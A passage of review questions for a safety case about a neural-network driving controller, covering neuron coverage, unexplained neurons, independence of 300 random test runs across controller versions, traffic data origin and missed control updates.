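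- **Have you checked whether timed coverage predicts failures on this controller?** The fragment can survive a negative answer, because the two situations are worth testing anyway. A negative answer would, however, make the search a weaker reason to think that few others are missing.
- **What have you done about the six unexplained neurons?** More searching may help, but the supplier shouldn't remove them from the total to raise the percentage.
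- **Are the 300 random runs separate from the search, and did they all use version 12?** If a run failed and the team retrained the controller, it needs 300 new ones. The coverage results don't carry over either, since neuron 17 in version 13 may respond to something completely different.
- **Where did the traffic in the random runs come from?** A bound based on motorway recordings from dry summer days doesn't apply to winter.
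- **Did any of the tests include late or missed control updates?** If not, the safety case needs separate evidence about timing.
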